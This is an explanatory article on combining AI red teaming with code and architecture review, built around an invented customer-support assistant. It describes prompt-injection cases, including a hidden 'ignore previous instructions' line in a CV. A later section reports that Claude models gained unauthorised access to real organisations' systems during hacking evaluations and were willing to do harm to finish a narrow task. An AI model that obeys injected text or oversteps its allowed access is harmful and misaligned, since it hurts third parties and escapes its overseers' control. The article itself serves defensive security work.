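# Combining AI red teaming with code and architecture review in security assessments

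## What a hybrid assessment examines

A hybrid security assessment examines a language model and the ordinary software around it as one system. The assessors give the model hostile inputs and measure how often it misbehaves. They also review the source code and the design for flaws an attacker could use. Products built on language models need both kinds of examination because someone can prompt the model to misbehave, the code around it can be faulty, or the design can let a fault in one place do damage in another.

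The people who do this work mostly come from two separate fields. Security specialists were attacking networks and reviewing code long before chatbots existed, and language model testing developed alongside with its own tools and conferences. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) draws on a review of 69 cybersecurity papers and 99 AI papers about red teams, groups that play the attacker so that defenders can learn. None of the cybersecurity papers reported an attack on an AI component. All of the AI papers did, but none described scanning a system for weaknesses or breaking into the software around the model.

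### A support assistant and its parts

In this invented example, a software vendor runs one customer-support assistant for several client companies, known as tenants. The assistant reads customers' written requests for help (tickets), looks up passages in the tenants' documents, issues refunds, and writes to a console where support staff follow each case.

Suppose a customer writes that a parcel arrived broken. The code that connects the parts receives the ticket and assembles an input for the model. It puts the system prompt at the top, which contains the vendor's standing instructions to be polite, answer only questions about orders, and refund no more than a certain amount. It then performs retrieval by searching the retrieval index, a store of passages from manuals, policies and past cases, and pasting the best matches into the input. Since many customers ask the same thing, the code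 keeps recent search results in a cache and reuses them.

The assembled text goes to the model, a program that predicts what comes next, one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. The model produces only text, so to issue a refund it writes a tool call, a structured request with details such as an order number and an amount, and the surrounding software carries it out. The software also passes the model's summary of the case to the staff console, a web page that displays the text with its formatting, links and pictures. The customer's chat window and the staff console together make up the user interface. All of this runs on the hosting, which consists of the servers, network, accounts, keys and logs.

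On this route the ticket crosses several trust boundaries, which are points where data or commands pass between parts of the system that deserve different levels of trust. Anyone can write a ticket, but far fewer people can edit the system prompt, and only the vendor's software should be able to move money.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection, text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions, is possible because the system prompt and the ticket reach the model as one piece of text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025) describes a recruiter who asks a model to assess whether a CV meets the requirements. The candidate has hidden text in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. If the model does so, it has treated the candidate's data as a command. This attack is indirect because the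 attacker has no access to the recruiter's system and only writes something the system will later read, which could also be a web page or a support ticket.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote the piece to warn security professionals against likening prompt injection to SQL injection. In SQL injection, an attacker types a fragment of a database command into a web form, and the database runs it. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which ensure that the database engine never interprets the visitor's entry as an instruction. A language model, by contrast, receives the system prompt, the user's request and the retrieved passages as a single stream of tokens, as Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) explains in its report on a survey by OWASP, a non-profit foundation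 that publishes software security guidance. Developers have no reliable way to mark some of those tokens as commands and others as data.

David C therefore thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never be fixed as completely as SQL injection, and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that a less privileged user tricks into acting for them. Developers can train a model to prioritize its instructions, or put a filter in front of it. These guardrails work most of the time, but an attacker can keep rephrasing an attack until one version gets past a filter for known phrases. David C puts more weight on deterministic controls, which are checks in ordinary code that give the same result for the same input whatever the model does.

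An attacker could almost certainly use prompt injection against the support assistant, so the assessor has to find out how often attempts work and what the assistant can do after one succeeds.

### The four defects

The assistant has four defects:

1. The retrieval cache ignores which company is asking, so one company's customers can receive passages that belong to another.
2. The refund limit exists only in the system prompt, and the refund software pays whatever amount the model requests.
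3. In 4 of 100 trials, the model follows instructions that a tester has hidden in a ticket.
4. The staff console loads remote images from any address that appears in the model's text.

The image defect can leak customer data, because a browser loading an image sends a request to the server named in the image's address, and that address can contain the data.

### The methods

In an architecture review, the reviewer examines a system's design, including its components, data flows and permissions, for ways an attacker could cause harm. This can happen before anyone has written code. The reviewer works from a threat model, which is a written account of what the owner wants to protect, from whom, and how an attack could come. A survey of red-teaming tools from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University gives an example similar to the support assistant. An office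 assistant can read and send email and has access to private company data. The attackers know something about the system and want that data, and the assistant may follow hidden instructions to send it to them. The threat model determines which tests are in scope and what counts as a failure.

Code review means reading the source code, configuration and dependencies (third-party software in the product), or analysing them automatically. Much of it is tracing data from a source, where untrusted data enters the program, to a sink, an operation that is dangerous if such data reaches it. In the assistant, the ticket is a source and the refund call is a sink.

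Penetration testing attacks the running system. Two of the definitions in *penetration testing*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), are relevant to a hybrid assessment. In one, testers work with all available documentation, including design documents and source code, so they don't have to start with only an outsider's knowledge of the system. According to another, most penetration tests look for combinations of weaknesses that together give more access than any single weakness would.

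Model-level testing sends hostile inputs to a model, or to the product containing it, and measures how often it misbehaves. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's stated aim under stated conditions. The third defect above is a result of this type.

Many people would call model-level testing "AI red teaming", but the phrase also has a wider sense, and a buyer who orders it may get either. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colour to a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. Cold War military simulations later made the term popular in the United States. Cybersecurity practitioners then used it for teams that try to break into a building or a network, and AI developers borrowed it from them, by which time its meaning had narrowed. CSET's *What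 Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?* (2023) describes a competition at the hacker conference DEF CON that August, co-hosted by the White House, where thousands of people tried to make eight language models misbehave, for instance by stating a false answer to a sum or revealing a fake credit card number. Participants did this by prompting the models and did not have to break into any system. CSET reports that some experts consider this kind of prompting closer to stress testing than to cybersecurity red teaming.

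Official definitions of AI red teaming tend to be broad. NIST defines it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", which would cover a faulty cache as well as a model that is easily manipulated. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) likewise includes infrastructure among its four areas. NVIDIA reports that industry roughly divides the work into content red teaming, which concerns what the model generates, and cybersecurity red teaming, which concerns the technology used to produce, transmit and display that output.

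Majumdar and colleagues call the two senses micro-level, which covers the model, and macro-level, which covers the system over its whole life. They criticize current practice for focusing on the model and neglecting the applications and people around it. Their macro level runs from the first proposal for the product, including whether the problem needs AI at all, to the product's retirement. A hybrid assessment is narrower than that but broader than prompting the model. It takes the product as a given and examines how an attacker could misuse it.

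### Reading code and sampling behaviour

A careful reviewer can reach conclusions from code about inputs that nobody has tried. For example, if the cache stores each search result under only the words of the search, two companies whose customers ask the same question will share one entry. The reviewer can see this in a few lines of code, and it holds for every question and every pair of companies. However, the reviewer may overlook those lines or lack access to them. Sinha and colleagues note that some ordinary software is a black box too, such as a closed service that the vendor reaches only over the network.

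Nobody can do this with the model. It consists of numbers that no person wrote, and Sinha and colleagues observe that people understand a model through its inputs and outputs. The system prompt shows what the vendor wanted, but not what the model will do. So testers have to sample the model's behavior, and do so repeatedly, because the same input can produce different outputs. *AVISE* (2026), a paper on a framework for testing the security of AI systems, cites an earlier finding that most language-model testing tools treat each run in isolation, even though the randomness of these systems calls for judging the runs together. OWASP's *AI security testing*, a chapter of its online guide the AI Exchange, asks testers of agents (models that act through tools) to report rates rather than a single pass or fail. For example, if the assistant's third defect has a true rate of 4 in 100, a tester who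 stopped after 20 independent trials would have a 44% chance of seeing no failures.

Finding no weaknesses in a model is weaker evidence of security than finding none in a line of code. CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* (2025) states that red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does.

The refund limit shows why testing the model cannot replace reviewing the code. A model-level tester might ask for an excessive refund two hundred times and be refused every time. But the refund software has no limit in it, so an attacker needs to succeed only once. A code reviewer can find the missing check in an afternoon without talking to the model. For the same reason, OWASP advises testers to bypass the model and send crafted tool calls directly to the software that is supposed to check them. It also warns that controls which exist only in a system prompt "are not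 enforced against injection". Security specialists at Amazon's cloud business and the SANS Institute, a training organisation, take the same position in guidance described by Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026). For retrieval, they say the software should limit each search to what the user may see, before any passage reaches the model.

A model-level tester would miss the cache defect for a different reason. The model works as intended, answering from the passages it receives, and a tester with only one company's account cannot tell that some of them came from another company. OWASP recommends querying the index directly under different identities and inspecting the results. If they include unauthorised passages, the retrieval system has failed the test even if the model does not use them, because the data has already crossed the trust boundary.

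Code reviewers have equally large blind spots. They could not have found the figure of 4 in 100 by reading the code. The image defect is hard to recognize with either method alone, because a code reviewer sees an ordinary web page that displays pictures, and someone reading a log of the model's outputs sees an odd-looking address. The danger becomes apparent only when someone considers both facts together. CSET similarly remarks that testing a language model by itself will not reveal failures that come from its interactions with other services.

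### The three strategies in the OWASP AI Exchange

OWASP sorts the testing of an AI system's security into three strategies.

Conventional security testing, which OWASP equates with penetration testing, covers the databases, the network, the development environment and every other route into the system except the model's input. An AI product has additional assets that attackers could steal or alter through these routes, such as the model's parameters and an agent's stored memory.

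Model performance validation runs the model on ordinary inputs and compares the results with the behaviour its owner specified. In security, it helps detect lasting changes to the model, which an attacker might cause by poisoning the training data or tampering with the model. Outside security, it catches ordinary errors and gradual drift.

In AI security testing, testers try attacks through the model's input, such as prompt injection and copying the model by sending it many queries.

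Validation would not find any of the support assistant's four defects, since none of them depends on an altered model. OWASP argues for collaboration between the other two strategies because some attacks need a step from each. An intruder might break into an agent's memory by conventional means and plant false information that later steers the agent's behaviour, or steal a copy of the model and use it to prepare an attack through the input. An attacker might also slip a backdoor into a training database and later send the input that triggers it. In the first example, a penetration tester would recognise the break-in and might stop there, while a model tester would start from the false information without asking how it got into memory. OWASP gives examples like these but no measurements. All three strategies test the system by running it, so a hybrid assessment adds the reading of code and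 design, which exposed the cache and the refund limit.

Sinha and colleagues describe the objections to merging AI red teaming with conventional security work: AI systems differ in kind from other software, their flaws need separate reporting centres and bounty programmes, and a structure taken from cybersecurity could stifle a young field while it is changing fast. They reply that an attacker will take the easiest path through the AI and the software, wherever the weaknesses are. This is a convincing argument for assessing both, but it is less conclusive about how to organise the reporting and repair of flaws afterwards. They also concede that many weaknesses of AI models have no known fix, whereas a small change to the code often fixes a conventional one.

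The same paper cites older work on dependable systems for the observations that secure components can interact to make an insecure system, and that the right controls can make a system secure even when its components are not. For the assistant, such a control would be a limit on the size of each refund, enforced by the refund software. The model would still follow hidden instructions in 4 of 100 trials, but no single refund could exceed the limit.

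## How the work is divided and scoped

Before testing the support assistant, the assessors have to agree who examines which part of it and how much each of them may see. Several published schemes divide the system in different ways, so who does a given task can depend on which scheme the team follows.

### The published schemes

The *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* from OWASP has four phases, each covering more of the product than the last. In the model phase, testers probe the model on its own for bias, harmful output and ways around the defences its developer trained into it. The implementation phase adds the guardrails and the retrieval index. Testers try to get past the system prompt and any filter in front of the model, or to poison the stored passages. In the system phase, they attack the deployed product, including its hosting, its suppliers' components and the model's connections to everything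 else. The runtime phase adds people and business processes. For the assistant, a tester might check whether support staff approve whatever the summary on their console recommends.

OWASP's model phase covers more than model-level testing. It also includes the model's origin, possible malware in the model file, and the security of the pipelines that supply its training data, which testers can't check by prompting the model. A vendor that rents its model from an AI company can't check much of this itself and has to rely on what that company discloses.

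OWASP's AI Exchange instead divides penetration tests of agents by component. The reasoning layer is the language model, where testers try prompt injection and attempt to replace the agent's goal with their own. The tool execution layer is the software that receives tool calls, and testers look for calls it should have refused or details they can alter. The infrastructure layer holds the gateways, credentials, keys and logs. The inter-agent communication layer carries messages between agents, where an attacker could tamper with a message or pose as another agent. The support assistant is a single agent, so it has nothing in this layer unless the vendor later adds another agent, such as one that checks for fraud. OWASP divides retrieval systems separately, into five layers: taking in documents, indexing them, retrieving passages, assembling the prompt and generating the output.

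The *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* (Huang et al., 2025), which the Cloud Security Alliance produced with the AI Exchange, covers twelve categories of threat, including manipulation of an agent's goals, poisoning of its knowledge base, exhaustion of its resources, and actions that nobody can trace afterwards. It excludes conventional application testing except in areas that directly involve agents, such as authentication. It also excludes threat modelling, risk ranking and advice on fixes, so a team that followed only this guide would have findings about the agent but would need other sources for the rest of a hybrid assessment.

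In every scheme, tests of access control, meaning the rules on who may read or do what, appear in more than one place:

| Scheme | Where tests of access control appear |
|---|---|
| OWASP guide, four phases | Model: violations of data access. Implementation: logins, roles and sessions. System: authorisation controls and ways around them. Runtime: unauthorised paths to data |
| OWASP AI Exchange, agents | Tool execution: unauthorised tool calls. Infrastructure: gateways and credentials. Inter-agent communication: false identities |
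| OWASP AI Exchange, retrieval | Ingestion: logins to document sources. Indexing: who may write to the index. Retrieval: permissions at the time of the search, and separation of tenants |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Authorisation and control hijacking: permissions and roles. Memory and context manipulation: leaks between sessions |

The OWASP guide has the most repetition because its phases overlap. The deployed system still contains whatever testers examined in the implementation phase.

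A team that gave each tester one layer could easily miss the assistant's cache defect. The AI Exchange puts cache handling in the indexing layer and tenant separation in the retrieval layer, and this defect is a failure of both. In Huang's categories it fits best under memory and context, along with leaks between sessions, although most people would call it a permissions problem. These schemes work better as checklists for a finished plan than for assigning work. OWASP describes its own guide as a concise list of techniques, not a full methodology.

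### A rule for assigning questions

A more reliable way to assign the work is to start from a specific harm and ask whether ordinary code could prevent it for every possible model output. If so, the harm goes to code and architecture review. If it depends on the model's output or actions, it goes to model-level testing. If it depends on both the model's output and how the software handles that output, the two teams test it together.

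If an attack gets the harmful output from the model with probability *p*, and the software then lets it through with probability *q*, the chance of harm per attempt is *p* × *q*. A deterministic control that always blocks the output makes *q* zero, so the chance of that harm is zero whatever the value of *p*.

A guardrail reduces *q*, but not to zero. If the assistant's vendor added a filter that blocked nine in ten of the hidden instructions that now succeed, the success rate would fall from 4 in 100 to 4 in 1,000. An attacker who sent a thousand tickets could still expect about four successes, assuming the attempts are independent and the attacker learns nothing from failures.

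Under this rule, the refund limit belongs to code and architecture review, because one comparison in the refund software could block an oversized refund whatever the model requests. The software lacks this comparison today, but the rule depends only on whether code could prevent the harm, and a reviewer who notices that it is missing has found the defect. Model-level testing still has to address the smaller question of whether the assistant will pay a refund within the limit to a customer who falsely reports a broken parcel. Checking the amount can't settle that, because it depends on how the model responds to the story.

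The cache defect also goes to code and architecture review. If the retrieval code never gives the model another company's passages, no question from a customer can make the model repeat them. OWASP's guide mentions a real case of the same type, in which attacks released at the 2024 Black Hat conference against Microsoft's Copilot assistant mostly exploited weak search permissions rather than weaknesses in the model.

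Model-level testing measures how often the assistant follows instructions in a ticket. The assessment team separately examines what those instructions can achieve through each tool and each screen that the model's text reaches.

The image defect needs a joint test because a leak depends on both the model's text and how the console handles it. OWASP's guide uses this flaw as an example and recommends controlling the model's output and sanitizing addresses elsewhere in the system. If the console loaded images only from the vendor's own servers, no model output could leak data through the image route, and a reviewer could confirm this in the code. But the console also displays links, which can carry customer data in their addresses too. As long as staff need working links, the risk still depends partly on what the model writes and whether somebody clicks.

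The rule also separates tasks that the published schemes group together. One of Huang's authorisation tests checks whether an agent's network access is restricted to an approved list of addresses, which a reviewer can usually determine from the configuration. In another, testers give an agent extra permissions for one task and then try to get it to use them for a different one. They need a running agent for this, and they also need to check the code that is supposed to withdraw the permissions.

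The rule's main weakness is that assessors can apply it only to harms they have thought of and routes they know about. An attacker can get around a limit on refunds if a forgotten second tool issues store credit. Assessors therefore need a map of the system's data flows before they can trust their assignments.

### What each level of access allows

An assessor who has only a customer's access to the interface can submit tickets with hidden instructions and count how many work, provided the effect is visible from outside. The assessor can't easily tell why an attack failed, because the model may have ignored it, a filter may have removed it, or the software may never have passed the text to the model. The assessor also can't see the staff console.

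OWASP cautions that testing from the outside doesn't suit every product. For systems deeply integrated into business processes, it suggests a grey-box test, in which the testers know part of how the system works, or an assumed-breach test, in which they start as if an attacker had already got in. An assumed-breach test of the assistant could start after the model has followed a hidden instruction. The testers would then spend their time finding out what the attacker can reach from there, instead of searching for an instruction the model will follow.

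Testers who have the system prompt and the logs can see where an attack stopped. A refund limit written in the prompt should also make them ask whether the refund software has one. If the logs record which passages the application retrieved and who owns them, even a tester with a single account might spot text from another company.

To find out whether the limit exists outside the prompt, testers have to read the source code or test the refund software directly. Access to the code also makes up for some of the time they lack, since an assessment often lasts a couple of weeks and a real attacker may have months. This is a reason to use the code even if a real attacker wouldn't have it and the tests are less realistic as a result. Access also improves the model-level tests, because testers who know exactly which tools exist and what inputs they accept can write attacks that use them.

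In the AI Exchange, OWASP describes two kinds of attack for testing evasion, which means feeding a model inputs that make it give wrong results. In a perfect-knowledge attack, testers have access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and can calculate which changes to an input push the model towards a wrong output. OWASP recommends this where an attacker could also have full access to the weights. In a zero-knowledge attack, the tools have access only to the model's outputs.

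Keeping a model's weights secret offers limited protection, because attackers can develop inputs on a substitute model. OWASP gives the example of a private model that estimates a horse's age from a photograph. A zero-knowledge search finds no feasible input that would do harm. The tester then trains a substitute model on an available database of horse pictures, uses full knowledge of the substitute to find misleading pictures, and tries them on the private model. Some work, and one would cause unacceptable harm, so the system fails. For the support assistant, the level of effort should depend on where the model comes from. If the vendor runs a model whose weights anyone can download, attackers can prepare on their own copy, and the assessors should too.

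CSET illustrates the choice of tools with a test of a bank's security. A tester who carries lockpicks can examine the locks, but the lockpicks may look suspicious to employees and ruin an attempt to talk past them. If the tools don't match what the bank most needs to protect, the test may give it a false sense of security. Limited access can mislead the owner of an AI product in the same way, so OWASP asks testers to set minimum coverage in advance and to report anything they didn't test as a finding. After an interface-only assessment of the assistant, the report should list the refund code as untested so that nobody assumes it was approved.

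### The team and the order of work

OWASP says a team testing agents needs expertise in both machine learning and offensive security. For retrieval systems, it asks for people who understand search engineering, because many failures there come from configuration, such as permissions that don't carry over from the original documents to the index. Its guide gives a longer list of skills, including social science, ethics, risk assessment and technical writing.

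A small product doesn't need a specialist for each of these. For the assistant, one person must be able to read the retrieval and refund code, and another must be able to design attack trials and interpret the counts. They also need some time from an engineer who knows how payments work and from someone who uses the staff console daily. The console user may be the only one who knows that staff click every link in a summary. One assessor should read everyone's notes, or the team might not connect the two halves of the image defect.

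The two OWASP publications suggest different starting points. The guide starts with the model, arguing that testers can catch many problems there early, reuse successful attack patterns as test cases for the rest of the system, and concentrate later work on the weaknesses that proved most serious. Testers then check whether each weakness still appears in the complete product. The AI Exchange starts with a threat model that lists every tool, data source, trust boundary and route by which outside text can enter. Testers then confirm that the controls work under normal conditions, because otherwise they can't tell whether a control failed under attack or never worked.

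Starting with the design makes more sense for a company that buys its model, because the company can't retrain the model and the design determines which kinds of misbehaviour can do damage. Testers who know about the refund tool will spend their trials on refunds rather than on getting the assistant to write rude text. The guide allows for this order, since OWASP says in it that teams won't carry out the phases in strict sequence in practice.

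Code review should come before most of the sampling, because the reviewers' findings may lead the vendor to rewrite the system prompt or change a tool. OWASP asks testers to use the same model version, prompts, tools, permissions and configuration as the live product, so after such a change they would have to measure the figure of 4 in 100 again. A few exploratory attacks at the start are still worthwhile, because they show the reviewers what kind of text the model can be made to produce. Joint tests come late, when the team has both a working attack and a dangerous operation to aim it at. Some tests can happen at any point because they don't involve the model. For example, OWASP says it may be quicker to test a content filter by writing the offending text by hand than by getting the model to produce it.

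The reasons for this order are all about saving time and money. A team with a fixed release date and a code reviewer who is free only in the last week can reasonably do the work in another order, as long as it plans for repeat measurements.

### Choosing an outside testing firm

Companies that hire a testing firm may get much less than a hybrid assessment. OWASP's *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling* explains how to distinguish meaningful adversarial testing from "jailbreak-only" offers, in which a firm runs known prompts for getting models to break their rules. Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* (February 2026) describes the criteria in some detail.

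OWASP distinguishes simple systems, such as chatbots that answer from company documents, from advanced ones that call tools or coordinate several agents. The support assistant issues refunds, so its owner should ask for the advanced tests even though the assistant looks simple to a customer. These tests include trying to get the assistant to use an administrator's tools on behalf of an ordinary user, and measuring how often it makes unsafe tool calls.

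According to Help Net Security, good signs in a testing firm include custom tests that turn up new findings, reproducible attacks that run over several turns of conversation, and human checks of every serious result. The firm should also be able to test systems that keep information from one session to the next. Bad signs include a stock library of jailbreaks presented as original work, promises of complete coverage or one-click testing, and severity scores that nobody can explain. A firm that examines the model's text but not its tool calls misses the risks that matter most in an agent.

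Buyers should also ask how the firm handles their data, including how long it keeps prompts and outputs and whether it passes customer data to another company's model. For potentially destructive tool calls, the firm should have an isolated environment and logs detailed enough to replay an attack step by step.

These criteria are sensible, but they are based on professional judgement, and Help Net Security reports no comparison of what different firms found. They also concern the testing of running systems, so a firm could meet nearly all of them, as the article describes them, without looking at the source code. Buyers of a hybrid assessment have to write code and architecture review into the contract separately, and should state which repositories, environments and accounts the firm will receive.

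### The test environment

The test environment needs its own architecture review. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during tests of the models' hacking ability in an outside partner's environment. The models were told they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner.

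Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs, six of which were involved. The earliest incident dated from April, and the review began only in late July, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of an isolated test environment. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time it published had not noticed anything.

In July, Anthropic regarded the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning how well their behaviour matches what their developers intend. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it put more of the blame on the models. It still called the incidents a failure of operational security, but it also named two alignment problems: the models may have explained away evidence that the systems were real, and they were willing to do harm to complete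 a narrow task. On either account, a properly closed network would have kept the models away from the three organisations.

According to Anthropic, it had been relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, and nobody had confirmed that the configuration was right. The sentence about internet access in the instructions was no more of a barrier than the refund limit in the assistant's system prompt.

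Anthropic now asks outside evaluators who test its pre-release models with reduced safeguards to verify before every evaluation that the test environment is isolated. By default, the environment may connect only to the service that runs the model. The evaluators must also state which targets and actions are in scope, and monitor each run live so they can stop it if it leaves that scope. The monitoring matters because isolation isn't always possible. The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident in August in which a Claude model took unauthorised actions on the live internet after the institute's testers had deliberately given it access.

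Testing a support assistant is far less dangerous than testing a model's ability to break into networks, but a poorly isolated test copy could still pay real money to a stranger or send a real customer's details to a tester's server. An assessor should trace every connection out of the test copy before the first attack. They should also check whether refund calls go to the live payment provider, whether the index contains tenants' real documents, whose server receives the request when the console loads a remote image, and who can read that server's logs.

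Each connection the assessors cut to isolate the copy makes it less like the product. Anthropic acknowledges the same trade-off and calls for a wider discussion of how to weigh the realism of internet access against its risks. A workable compromise for the assistant is to keep the model's real prompt and tool descriptions but send its refund calls to a stand-in that records each request and pays nothing. The assessors then test the real refund software separately, with made-up orders and no connection to a bank.

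## Architecture review: mapping what an attacker can reach

An architecture reviewer uses design documents, configuration and conversations with the engineers to find out how an outsider's text can reach the model and what the model's output can trigger.

### From components to a matrix

The reviewer begins by listing the components, from the support assistant's chat window to its hosting, along with outside systems such as the payment provider. In *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models*, Brauchler (2024), a technical director at the security consultancy NCC Group, asks for documentation of every system upstream and downstream of the model, including the data formats they expect. Brauchler also recommends giving the testers access to an expert on the system, because they can answer some questions with less effort through an interview than through an attack.

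The reviewer then draws an arrow for every movement of data and notes who could have written that data, since a component's label can be misleading. The assistant's retrieval index, for example, holds past cases as well as internal documents, and those cases contain tickets that customers wrote. An attacker could send a ticket in March and have its text reach the model in June, while the assistant is helping somebody else.

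*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) discusses a similar chatbot for a furniture shop. The paper rates the risk from the chatbot's retrieved passages as low because it assumes they come from inside the company and include no product reviews. That assumption doesn't hold for the support assistant.

The next step is to mark the trust boundaries. Most engineers will mark the line between the customer and the vendor, and the lines between tenants. They may forget the boundary between the model and the refund software, since both run on the vendor's own servers. NCC Group's *Analyzing Secure AI Design Principles* gives the rule that a model deserves only as much trust as whoever wrote the least trusted text it reads. The assistant reads tickets from strangers, so its output needs checking just as the tickets do.

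After finishing the diagram, the reviewer lists every place where untrusted text enters the model's input. The assistant has three: the current ticket, the past cases, and the manuals and policies that each tenant's staff write. The reviewer leaves the system prompt off the list as long as only the vendor can edit it.

A second list covers everything the model's output can trigger. That output can pay a refund, answer the customer in the chat window, or appear on the staff console. The list includes read-only tools, which reviewers sometimes leave out, because reading can also do harm. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) treats a web address as security-critical even in a read-only tool, because fetching an address that an attacker chose already affects the outside world. The staff console does this when it loads an image.

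The last step is to pair the two lists. In *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, a talk at the 2025 Black Hat security conference, Brauchler recommends doing this with a source/sink matrix. He uses the terms more broadly than code reviewers do. A source is any system that supplies the model's input, and a sink is anything that uses its output. The reviewer looks for people who can put text into a source and would gain from reaching a particular sink. In Brauchler's example, text in a user's own profile poses no threat to the replies that user receives, but it becomes dangerous if the model can also write to the application's internal configuration. Course slides from UT Austin also describe attacks as a source of influence paired with a dangerous sink, and credit the idea to OpenAI.

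For the support assistant, the matrix has nine cells:

| Effect of the output | Current ticket (any customer) | Past cases (earlier customers) | Manuals and policies (tenant's staff) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays a refund | Design finding: the writer can receive any amount | Design finding: a stranger's text can change what another customer receives | Design finding: an employee can raise refunds without authority |
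| Answers in the chat window | Test: can the writer extract the system prompt or other customers' details from past cases? | Test: can a stranger's text give another customer false instructions? | Test, low priority: the tenant can identify the author |
| Appears on the staff console | Joint test: can an image address carry case data out? | Joint test: same route, planted in advance | Joint test, low priority |

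For each cell, the reviewer asks what would stop a hostile author if the model did everything the author wanted. In the top row, the only control in the design documents is the refund limit in the system prompt, which can't stop a model that is following the ticket's instructions.

This is the assistant's second defect, and the reviewer found it before anyone sent a prompt or measured how often attacks on the model succeed. All three cells in the row result from the same missing check, so a single limit in the refund software would fix all three. A code reviewer should still confirm the finding, in case a programmer added a limit and never documented it.

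The other cells depend at least partly on the model's behaviour, so they become tests. A larger agent with ten sources and fifteen tools has 150 cells, and the reviewer can save time by first crossing out any where the source's author could already do the same thing without the model.

### The model as a threat actor

In NCC Group's method, which Brauchler calls "Models As Threat Actors", the reviewer replaces every model in the diagram with an attacker and asks what the attacker could do with the model's connections. This avoids arguments with engineers, who often object to a finding like the refund limit by saying that the model has never paid out too much. A more precise version replaces only the models that receive untrusted text.

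For the support assistant, the reviewer can imagine a customer who has the model's access. This customer could read every passage that the retrieval code delivers, write to a page in an employee's browser, and order refunds. A company wouldn't let a customer order refunds without a limit, so it shouldn't let the model do so either. Brauchler's general rule is that designers should deny a model access to any asset that they would deny to an attacker.

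His 2024 paper describes four kinds of attack on a typical application. In the first, the attacker uses the model to reach data or functions that the ordinary user interface blocks. In the second, the attacker exploits text that persists between users, such as the assistant's past cases. In the third, the attacker poisons the training data. In the fourth, the attacker targets things the model holds or uses, such as a secret key written into the system prompt or the expensive computers that run the model.

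Brauchler makes the stronger claim in *Analyzing Secure AI Architectures* that there is no secure way to show a model untrusted data and also trust its output. This is due to the same weakness that makes prompt injection possible, and the weakness spreads from one model to the next. A second model that reads the first one's output is indirectly reading the attacker's text, even if it is a "watchdog" model meant to check the first. The assistant could infect itself this way if its summaries of finished cases went into the retrieval index.

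The claim is about what a designer can guarantee. The support assistant ignores most hidden instructions, and its summaries are useful to staff, but the designer can't predict which instructions it will follow. Brauchler bases the claim on this weakness and on his team's experience attacking dozens of applications, and he offers no formal proof.

He also makes an exception for values that have no room for instructions, such as a number or an item from a fixed list. An untrusted model can safely pass these on if ordinary code checks their type. If a malicious product description distorts a suggested purchase quantity, the worst result is a wrong quantity, which the buyer can reject. This exception wouldn't help with the refund defect, because the harm there is a wrong refund amount, which would still pass the type check.

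The Black Hat talk opens with three attacks on applications whose developers had relied on guardrails. In one, the testers ran their own code and reached an internal cloud environment. In another, a retrieval system exposed administrator, root and default passwords. In the third, they took control of administrators' sessions. The slides don't identify the clients or describe the steps, so they show how serious the damage can be but not how common it is.

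At the same conference, a researcher got an AI customer-service agent to email him the contents of a customer database, according to SC Media's *Sloppy AI defenses take cybersecurity back to the 1990s, researchers say*. He had built the agent with Microsoft's Copilot Studio and modelled it on a bot used by the consulting firm McKinsey. Brauchler gives a simpler example of an assistant that can check the weather and buy products. When the user asks about the weather, the weather service replies that it is sunny and that the assistant should buy a hundred copies of a book. The assistant can place the order because the same model reads the forecast and has access to the purchasing tool.

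### Limiting what the model can do

The simplest designs restrict what the model can do without changing the model itself. Under the principle of least privilege, each component has only the permissions it needs for its current task. NCC Group applies this principle to each model call. When untrusted text enters the input, the surrounding code should withdraw any tool that the text's author couldn't use directly.

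A support assistant can handle refund requests even though it always reads untrusted text. Customers are entitled to ask for refunds, but not to set the amount or claim for another person's order. The refund software can therefore give the model's tool call the authority of a customer's request and treat it exactly like a request from the vendor's website.

NCC Group recommends that the surrounding code attach the user's own session credentials to each call, without ever showing them to the model. If a developer forgets this step, the software rejects the call. If the model instead has broad permissions and each call is checked afterwards, a forgotten check leaves the function open to everyone. For the same reason, ordinary code should look up the customer's identity instead of accepting it from the model.

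Some actions need a person's approval. The approval button has to work independently of the model and show the real action. Brauchler describes a model that asks the user to approve a friend request while the underlying call transfers money. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues add that tired or overloaded people will approve unsafe actions, so if an assistant asks staff to confirm every small refund, they may start clicking yes without reading.

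### Separating trusted and untrusted text

Other designs keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. Brauchler considers the gatekeeper the easiest of these to build. One instance of the model talks to the user and can call sensitive functions. When a response needs a summary of product reviews, for example, ordinary code sends the reviews to a second instance that has no such functions, then combines the two outputs for the user. The code replaces the summary with a placeholder in the conversation history, so the first instance never receives it. Both instances can run on the same underlying model.

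Larger products may need an orchestrator that passes each request to one of several single-purpose instances without reading the instances' output. This design fails if an attacker can influence any text the orchestrator reads. A state machine changes the available tools at each stage of the conversation. It suits rigid procedures such as IT support, but users who change their minds may get stuck in a stage that can't help them.

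Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns that share a principle. Once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action.

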